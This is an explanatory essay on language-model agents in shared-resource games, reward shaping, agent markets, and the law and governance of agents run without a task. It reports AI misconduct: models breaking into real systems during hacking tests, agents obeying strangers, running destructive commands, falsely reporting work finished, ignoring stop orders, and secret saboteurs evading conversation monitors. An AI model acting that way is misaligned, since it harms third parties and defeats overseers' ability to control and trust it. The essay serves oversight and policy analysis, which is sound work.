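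In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they choose their catches privately, the software announces the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100:

hₜ₊₁ = min(100, 2(hₜ − Hₜ))

Here hₜ is the stock at the start of month t and Hₜ is the total catch. The stock does not shrink as long as the agents take at most half of it, because 2(hₜ − Hₜ) is then at least hₜ. From a full lake, they can take 50 tons every month, or 10 each. A run lasts 12 months, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

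The margin for error is small:

| Monthly catch each agent aims for | Stock at the start of each month | Catch per agent over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30, then 0 | 39 tons |
| 20 tons | 100, then 0 | 20 tons |

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. The stock falls to 80 tons, and the group can restore it by catching only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16. The group as a whole catches 10 tons less because the extra fish taken in the first month would have doubled. If all five agents take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake.

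Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most models never preserved it for the full 12 months. Several models averaged exactly 20 units per agent, the amount each agent gets when the group uses up everything at once.

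Some of these failures probably came from poor arithmetic rather than greed. A model's success in GovSim correlated strongly with its ability to choose a sustainable catch in a separate test. Even the best models chose one in at most 30 per cent of cases when they had to decide alone. Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by about 22 per cent more than those that could.

The researchers also added to agents' memories a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of universalization, the moral habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped simply because they no longer had to calculate it. Telling agents the limit without mentioning everyone else would distinguish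 between the two explanations.

Cooperation was fragile even among GPT-4o agents. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

### Newer models in harsher versions

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports much better results for a similar game. Four agents share a pool that holds up to 120 dollars and doubles each round. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3 and three other models preserved the pool in all five of their runs. One of the three was GPT-4o, which had succeeded in only 53 per cent of GovSim runs, so better models can't fully explain the difference.

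Borah's game also differs from GovSim in awarding points for restraint. An agent earns one point for every three dollars it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool, so taking another three dollars gains it 1 point and loses it 0.75.

Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. Groups of GPT-5 agents still preserved the pool in every run when that agent was a "boss" who could take at most 30 dollars a round. When it was a "king" with no limit, they failed in every run, after an average of 3.8 rounds. GPT-4o groups survived every run of both games. For GPT-5, at least, limiting the most powerful agent mattered more than whether the group could cooperate among equals.

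Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a bill to the fishery. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round, and leaves permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. Some groups could also pass laws, written as short programs that the software then carried out. The table shows how many runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving when the lake could hold 100 tons:

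| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Laws raised the overall rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents used up the lake in fewer than three rounds on average, so even some recent models can't solve the basic problem. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, and the lake lasted in all five runs, but on average fewer than two of the five agents were left at the end. Those runs would have counted as complete successes under GovSim's survival rate.

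Rehm's harshest version shrinks the lake until it can sustain only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents. Only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Agents often proposed exiling members, but almost always voted against it. When Rehm gave groups a treasury of 100 tons, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and proposals that named members for exile fell from 118 to 15. Five agents need seven more tons a round than this lake can provide, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds.

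However, the treasury paid nothing until the agents passed a law to distribute it, and all 11 successes came from three of the eight models. Letting agents reason for longer before acting also produced 11 successes, so an operator who looked only at starvation would rate the two remedies equally, but all of these successes involved removing members.

The agents' votes also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. With no extra note, agents in the harshest conditions accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A one-sentence note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't determine what language-model agents will do.

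*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt fixed and changed only how fast a shared energy reserve renewed. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each had to maintain their own electricity supply and could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew as fast as they needed. When their needs exceeded its fastest possible renewal by 20 per cent, they drew it down within five to seven rounds to a level at which it renewed more slowly, which reduced their own later supply.

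Selfishness does not fully explain this. The team calculated that purely self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve. The models behaved more like agents that valued the future less, although nobody had given them a discount factor. The models did have an explicit goal, and being able to talk might have helped them, as it did in GovSim.

### Policies that learn from the incentives

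Agents that learn by reinforcement inside these games show more directly what the incentives encourage than language models do, because language models bring habits from earlier training. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning agents play GovSim's fishery. When a single learned choice applies to all of them, each catches the full 120 tons a year. In a set-up where the agents can act differently, the lake also survives, but they average 113 tons, and some catch much more than others.

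In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied how scarcity affects such learning. They called their games sequential social dilemmas, because cooperating or defecting took a series of actions rather than a single choice. In one game, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. Although a hit earned no points, it left more apples for the shooter. The agents learned to fire rarely when apples were plentiful and more often when they were scarce.

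Melting Pot, a later project by Leibo and colleagues, tests whether trained agents' learned behaviour holds up among unfamiliar agents, using more than 80 scenarios. In some of them, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that is picked clean never recovers. A population whose members have learned to restrain their harvesting may still lose its apples to a single newcomer that overharvests, much as GPT-4o's fishing groups suffered when a greedy newcomer joined.

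An operator can also have software learn which incentives to set. The AI Economist, a project that Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2020, trained workers and a tax authority together. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. They differed in skill, and work took effort. The tax authority chose a rate for each income bracket, divided the revenue equally among the workers, and received a reward based on equality multiplied by total output.

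Compared with having no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered output by 11 per cent. It also scored 16 per cent higher than a well-known formula from tax economics on the combined measure, which multiplies equality by output. The gain in equality outweighs the lost output only because the designers chose this measure. An authority rewarded for output alone would have had no reason to accept the loss.

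The workers also learned to shift income between tax years to pay less. The authority could adjust to this over many simulated lifetimes, but the operator of a persistent environment may have to correct a bad tax while the agents are subject to it.

### Fines, bonuses and the best policy

Fines work much like prices for an agent that weighs costs against benefits. Such an agent will break a rule if

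g > qF

where g is what it gains, F is the fine and q is the chance that the software catches it. If a theft brings in ten credits and the fine is 20, theft pays unless the software catches at least half of all thieves. A larger fine helps only up to the thief's balance, since the software can't collect 200 credits from an agent that has 15. If agents also need credits to recharge, even a modest fine for petty theft can turn into a death sentence.

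Bonuses can go wrong too. In one experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a reward for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The practice of adding them to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. Their safe form is

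F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F now stands for the added reward for moving from state s to state s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. Over a long run starting in state s₀, the added rewards sum to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later term cancels. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus without this form, there are some transition rules and original rewards for which the bonus changes the best policy.

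Take a world with two states, A and B, and γ at 0.9. An agent in A can stay there for 1 point per step or move to B for nothing. From B it can only go back to A, also for nothing. Staying in A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. Now suppose a designer who wants the agent to explore adds 9 points for entering B:

| Policy, starting in A | Original reward | With 9 points for entering B | With a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B |
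|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move back and forth | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |

The plain bonus makes moving back and forth the best policy. The potential also gives 9 points for entering B but takes away 10 for leaving. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 at the moment the agent enters, and the two cancel.

This theorem is of little use when there is no original objective to preserve. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good, and adding a potential doesn't change that. A bonus that makes one policy better than another, such as a reward for exploring, therefore can't follow the theorem's formula. It becomes the agent's objective rather than an aid to reaching another one.

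The theorem might still help with an agent that learns from curiosity, since that agent has a reward to preserve, but the theorem assumes a fixed reward and a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns. It also doesn't cover removing agents that run out of energy, because removal changes which states an agent can reach rather than the points it gets in them.

### Markets among agents

An operator could give agents budgets and let them trade instead of setting each reward or fine. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues propose designing such markets before they develop without planning. They call a market among agents a "sandbox economy" and describe it by how it began and how freely money and goods can move between it and the human economy. They expect that, if current trends continue, a large agent economy will emerge with few barriers between the two.

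The researchers propose auctions in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget. If two agents want the same hour of computing time, the higher bidder gets it and has less to spend on other things, so nobody has to rank the agents' projects. The researchers also suggest "mission economies", which would direct trade towards shared goals, and systems for establishing agents' identities and holding someone accountable.

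Equal budgets do not guarantee fair outcomes, however. A more capable model may get more from the same budget by negotiating better prices, and its advantage could grow with every trade. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn about inequality and about failures that spread through the whole economy. A closed market would contain a crash but would be less useful to people outside it. Firms run by language models may also collude rather than compete, as they did in *Institutional AI*.

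Markets also can't protect something that nobody owns. An agent in GovSim's fishery that sold its catch would have even more reason to overfish, because the price of a fish wouldn't include the value of the fish it could have produced by next month. One remedy is to issue 50 one-ton fishing permits each month, ten to an agent, and let agents trade them. An agent that needs 12 tons could buy two permits from one that needs only eight. The stock would stay at 100 tons because the software refused any catch without a permit, while trade would only determine who caught the fish.

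The hardest objection to using a market among agents without tasks is that the operator creates much of the demand the market satisfies. If agents bid for an hour in the library because they pay their energy bills with what they earn from essays, the price of that hour will rise whenever the operator raises the bills, even if nobody reads the essays.

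## Responsibility for agents that run without a task

An operator who raises the energy bill in a simulated town changes what the agents do, but still hasn't decided what they are for. Outside the simulation, the lack of a purpose becomes a legal problem. A regulator approves a medical device for a particular use, testers check whether it works for that use, and a court may ask whether the doctor used it as the maker intended. If an agent runs without a task, regulators, testers and courts have no purpose to compare its behaviour with.

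An agent's stated purpose doesn't by itself settle who is responsible for its actions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills, although each model had a specific, fictional target. A commentator in Fortune (2026) asked who is responsible when an agent "acts outside its intended boundaries". Boundaries matter even more for an agent without a task, because they are all that anyone can have intended for it.

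### How the EU AI Act treats purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so an agent can fall under the Act even if nobody gave it a goal. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, implicit objectives may come from a system's training data or its interaction with its environment, and people can infer them from its behaviour. Szeider's agents, which chose their own projects when the prompt set none, fit this description well.

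The Act's duties are harder to apply. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because of its "intended purpose", such as sorting job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The Act defines this as the use that the provider, the company behind the system, specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Suppose a task-free agent on a small firm's computer finds a folder of job applications and starts ranking them. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but no provider specified it. Under the Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, but this firm didn't change anything. A court could find that the firm chose the use when it read the ranking and interviewed the people at the top. That would be reasonable, but the argument works only when a human decision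 leads to the harm. If the agent emailed rejections to the other applicants by itself, nobody at the firm would have made that choice.

Such cases will stay theoretical for a while. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption would probably cover an experiment like TerraLingua. Playing games is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

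The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend much less on purpose. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the heaviest apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, whatever its users do with it.

### Guidance for agents

Guidance written specifically for agents is easier to apply to agents without a task. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data and decide which actions need a person's approval. Both steps make sense for an agent without a task. The framework's first recommendation, to choose suitable uses for agents, is hard to follow for the operator of such an agent.

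The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists its priorities as identity, authorisation and security. An operator can identify an agent and specify who may instruct it and what it can reach without knowing what it will decide to do. The paper's experiment shows why authorisation is difficult in practice.

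### Six agents and twenty visitors

The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, the program that many Moltbook agents used. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail.

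Shapira and colleagues distinguish three kinds of people and organisations involved with an agent. The owner sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions. The provider supplies the underlying model. A non-owner can talk to the agent but has no authority over it, whatever name appears beside their messages.

The agents often failed to keep these roles apart. They followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The team counted at least ten significant security breaches. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed that it had not.

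In one case, a visitor named Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting the email account. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her a second time. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

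Ash asked for permission before doing something drastic, but Natalie gave both approvals, rather than Ash's owner, Chris. A rule requiring a person to approve destructive actions would not have prevented this unless it also specified which person. Ash also caused the damage while trying to satisfy a polite request, so a search for hostile aims would have found none.

The agents answered routine emails and referred suspicious ones to their owners, and some attempts to subvert them failed. The timeline on the project's website labels four of its sixteen cases as defensive.

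Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also left out OpenClaw's own security precautions, which include not letting strangers talk to an agent directly. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures can happen, but an operator can't use it to judge how likely they are in a more careful set-up.

It is also only partly about agents acting on their own, because people started most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted. Ash kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. An agent loosely instructed to check its email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. This is mildly encouraging for assigning responsibility, since investigators could often trace an action to something a person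 wrote. They would then have to establish whether that person had the right to give the order.

### From an offline copy to a live game

Agents can also enter a shared world in stages, starting where they can do little harm. Google DeepMind plans to do this with Fenris Creations (formerly CCP Games), the Icelandic studio behind EVE Online. Google has bought a minority stake in the studio. The law firm Ashurst, which advised on both the investment and DeepMind's research partnership, describes the two as separate.

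Moufarek and Bolton chose EVE partly for its demands on memory and planning. An agent there must also learn new skills without forgetting old ones, and cope with thousands of others who may cooperate, compete or negotiate. In EVE Frontier, a newer game in the same universe, an agent also faces rules that can change, because players can program some of the game's structures.

| Stage | Who else is there | What researchers could study | What a mistake could damage |
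|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of EVE Online | No live players | Memory, planning and learning | The copy |
| EVE Frontier | People playing a game still in development | How people and agents share a changing world | Players' current progress |
| EVE Online and EVE Vanguard, a shooting game | The full player base | Whether agents make the games better for people | An economy that players have built since 2003 |

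The order is sensible, but the condition for the last step is vague. Moufarek and Bolton would consider the live games "only when capabilities are mature", which is a test of skill. An agent skilled at winning players' trust and then stealing from their hangars would pass. Their plan doesn't specify a safety test, who would judge it, or what result would send agents back to an earlier stage.

EVE Frontier may also be a weaker test of persistence than the plan implies. PlayGround.ru's *Игроки EVE Frontier платят за доступ к сырой альфе* reports that the developers erase all progress every two or three months. An agent there could not carry out a year-long plan. The resets limit how long damage lasts, which is useful at this stage, but that benefit would disappear once agents moved to EVE Online.

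*Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* (Kaser, 2026) reports that Fenris cut jobs on 30 November 2026, mainly in the teams behind Frontier and Vanguard. The studio is also moving Frontier to an open beta, so a smaller team may have to supervise the public's first encounter with DeepMind's agents.

Moufarek and Bolton report no results from agents in EVE. Anthropic has some, described in Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, but its agents had assigned goals, such as making a profit. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* announces a 320-kilometre race for AI pilots, which also sets a goal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes agents completing a different game, one with an ending. These examples may show that agents can fly, trade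 and build, but they are poor evidence of how agents would behave in EVE without an assigned goal.

### Consent, data and fairness

EVE's players are famously outspoken, but the announcement caused no significant backlash, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *They have the biggest bullsh\*t detectors on the planet* (2026). This doesn't mean the players consented, because the same article calls the concrete plans vague, and people can't object to an arrangement that nobody has described to them.

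It is particularly unclear how players' data will be treated. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG* reports that the first research will examine player behaviour on isolated servers. Yet 9to5Google quotes Fenris as promising offline versions of the game with no connection to Tranquility, the live server. A disconnected copy has no live players to observe. The researchers may plan to use records of past play, or the news reports may be wrong. Fenris could resolve this by publishing a list of the data it will share. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* asks what players will get besides "having their actions tracked and catalogued".

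Aura Guidance, EVE Online's helper for new players, shows what a clear answer would have to cover. It draws on more than 5.8 million messages that players wrote in a help channel over nine months. PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players* reports that anyone can turn the helper off, but this doesn't withdraw the messages a player has already written. The game's executive producer said that the helper "is not generative AI", while Moufarek and Bolton write that it uses Gemini, a generative model. The helper may have changed between the two statements, but a player who objects to generative AI would still have trouble working out whether to use it.

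A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that people are greedier and crueller in games than elsewhere, so an agent that learned from them might become malicious. This concern is especially relevant to EVE, where deceit and scams are established ways to succeed. However, learning how scams work could also help an agent avoid them, and nobody can tell from an agent's profits alone whether it has learned to run scams or to avoid them.

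Agents could also make competition unfair, because an agent can watch a market all night and its owner may be able to afford a better model than other players can. Anthropic's *Project Deal* provides some evidence that the choice of model matters. Employees had Claude agents trade real belongings for them, which produced 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In a parallel run, people whose agents used a stronger model got better outcomes. EVE's players already differ greatly in wealth and free time, but a paid agent could let a player buy almost unlimited playing time.

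One way to avoid the problem is to exclude human players. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026) describes SpaceMolt, a persistent space game for agents only, where an owner chooses a faction and needs to do nothing more. Agents can't put human players at an unfair disadvantage there, but DeepMind can't use the game to learn how people and agents coexist. *DeepMind using an offline EVE Online sandbox*, an opinion piece, argues that Fenris's promise about the live game is incomplete. The later plan partly supports this argument, since DeepMind now openly describes conditions for entering the live game.

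### Certifying the model or the deployment

Regulators could certify a model once and let any operator use it. This would be cheap for operators, and the provider knows the model best. It would also cover hazards that don't depend on the agent's environment, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

However, the failures in *Agents of Chaos* arose from the combination of a model with memory, tools and people who could message it. In Emergence AI's mixed town, characters on the same Gemini model broke the rules at very different rates, so a certificate for Gemini alone would have given the operator little warning of the difference. The obvious response is to certify the whole deployment, including the prompt, the tools, the memory and the other agents.

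This takes far more resources, because each test must run an entire world. Suppose the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one town in twenty will collapse. If the true rate were one in twenty, the chance of n towns in a row surviving would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. The operator would therefore need 59 runs without a collapse.

The certificate would also go out of date quickly. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instructions, and players of EVE Frontier can change part of the world. A rule might require new tests after specified changes, such as a new model, a new tool that affects other people's property, or the arrival of a different group of agents. Small changes could still add up without triggering the rule, so the operator should retest at fixed intervals too.

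It isn't known how well agents' behaviour in an offline copy predicts their behaviour among people. DeepMind is well placed to find out. Before moving agents to Frontier, it could publish predictions based on the offline runs, including how often the agents will break agreements or provoke complaints, and then report the results.

### Telling people which players are agents

Labels would let players decide whether to trust, avoid or complain about an agent. The AI Act already requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious.

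A label is useful only if someone has checked it. PC Gamer notes that Moltbook had no real way to stop people from posing as agents. In a live game, the problem is the opposite, with agents posing as people. A game studio could require operators to register their agents and could link each registration to an account and a responsible owner. Honest operators would comply, but those secretly running agents to make money probably would not, so the studio would still have to look for unlabelled agents.

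Identification also has to cover the people giving orders. Ash had a name, an account and a known owner, yet it took instructions from a visitor. A label can't check whether a sender has authority, so Ash's software needed a runtime gate to do so before resetting the account.

Players might gang up on agents labeled as such or exploit them, which would harm the agents' owners and distort research into how players and agents get along. Fenris has already tested Aura Guidance by giving it to a random selection of new players and comparing how many stay with and without it. A similar test, with the players' agreement, could show how much labels change the way people treat agents.

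### Logs and early signs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and found the three break-ins, about one in every 47,000 runs. A sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed them. But the review took place after the models had broken in, so logs are better for establishing what happened than for preventing it.

*Agents of Chaos* gives another reason to record agents' actions as well as their messages, because some of its agents' reports falsely claimed that work was finished. In Anthropic's EVE experiment, monitors that read only the agents' conversations caught 30 to 40 per cent of the agents secretly instructed to sabotage their team, according to Dutchcowboys. When most agents are harmless, a monitor can also flag more innocent agents than saboteurs. If 10 of 1,000 agents are saboteurs, a monitor that catches 40 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of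 the others will flag 4 saboteurs and about 10 innocent agents.

Keeping complete logs reduces the privacy of other people in the world, because an agent's record of a conversation includes what the other person wrote. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and those who use such systems must normally keep the logs for at least six months. An operator whose agent has no intended purpose may have no such duty, even though the agent's behaviour is harder to reconstruct without logs.

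The log could give early warning of harm if researchers knew which signs to look for. In Emergence's all-Claude town, a week of monitoring would have found nothing. In EVE, betraying an ally is often legitimate play, so it isn't necessarily a warning sign. Researchers would first need many long runs with known outcomes to establish which early behaviour predicts harm that players have not accepted by joining the game.

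### When to stop

A stopping rule states in advance what will make the operator halt the agents. It is most useful when the operator has a reason to carry on, such as an audience watching or a run that has already cost a lot. If nobody has defined success for the agents, the rule also at least defines what counts as failure.

Choosing the trigger is difficult. If Emergence had stopped any town after its tenth crime, it would have ended the Gemini town, where every agent survived, but not the GPT-5-mini town, where the ten agents committed two crimes between them and then all starved. A better rule would combine several measures, such as deaths, uses of dangerous tools and attempts to reach systems outside the world. But more triggers mean more false alarms, and an operator who has overridden several may ignore the next one.

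The operator must also be able to enforce the decision. Some agents in Emergence's second study reportedly continued after an order to stop, and the OpenClaw agents could edit the files containing their instructions. The off switch therefore has to be in software the agents can't change, and it should disable their tools rather than send them a message.

Agents are easy to stop in an offline copy, because researchers can save the world, switch off the agents and restore an earlier state. In EVE Online, an agent might have sold ships, borrowed money and promised to defend an ally by the time someone switched it off. Reversing all its actions could undo trades between people who never dealt with it. An operator could limit this problem by capping what an agent may owe or own, but the cap would make the agent a less realistic participant in the economy.

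### Naming someone to pay

An agent can't compensate anyone from its own resources, so several proposals end with a rule that makes a named operator responsible for it. A victim then has to prove only what the agent did and who was running it, not what it was for. The rule also gives the operator a financial reason to keep logs, check identities and stop the agent in time.

A simple rule that holds the owner responsible falls short in the case of Ash, because Chris owned both the agent and the email account it reset. Making him responsible for his own loss would leave out Natalie, who approved the reset; the researchers who gave the agent such broad access; and the provider whose model followed her request. A rule could make the owner pay outsiders, then let the owner recover money from anyone else at fault. This would spare victims a long dispute over causes, but the owner would need logs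 good enough to win that dispute later.

Small operators are also hard to hold responsible, because a hobbyist may not be able to pay for serious harm, and thousands of people run their own agents on a platform like Moltbook. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers would need failure rates to set a price, and studies like *Agents of Chaos* were not designed to measure them. High premiums might also end harmless experiments without affecting anonymous operators.

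Providers can sometimes be held liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. People can expect an agent not to wipe an email account at a stranger's request, even if nobody has decided what the agent is for.

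In the EVE partnership, DeepMind develops the agents and Fenris runs the game world. Google holds its stake under a separate agreement. If an agent in Frontier caused a player to lose something paid for with real money, DeepMind and Fenris could each point to the other's role in the loss. They could prevent this by announcing, before the first agent enters the game, which of them will handle the player's claim.
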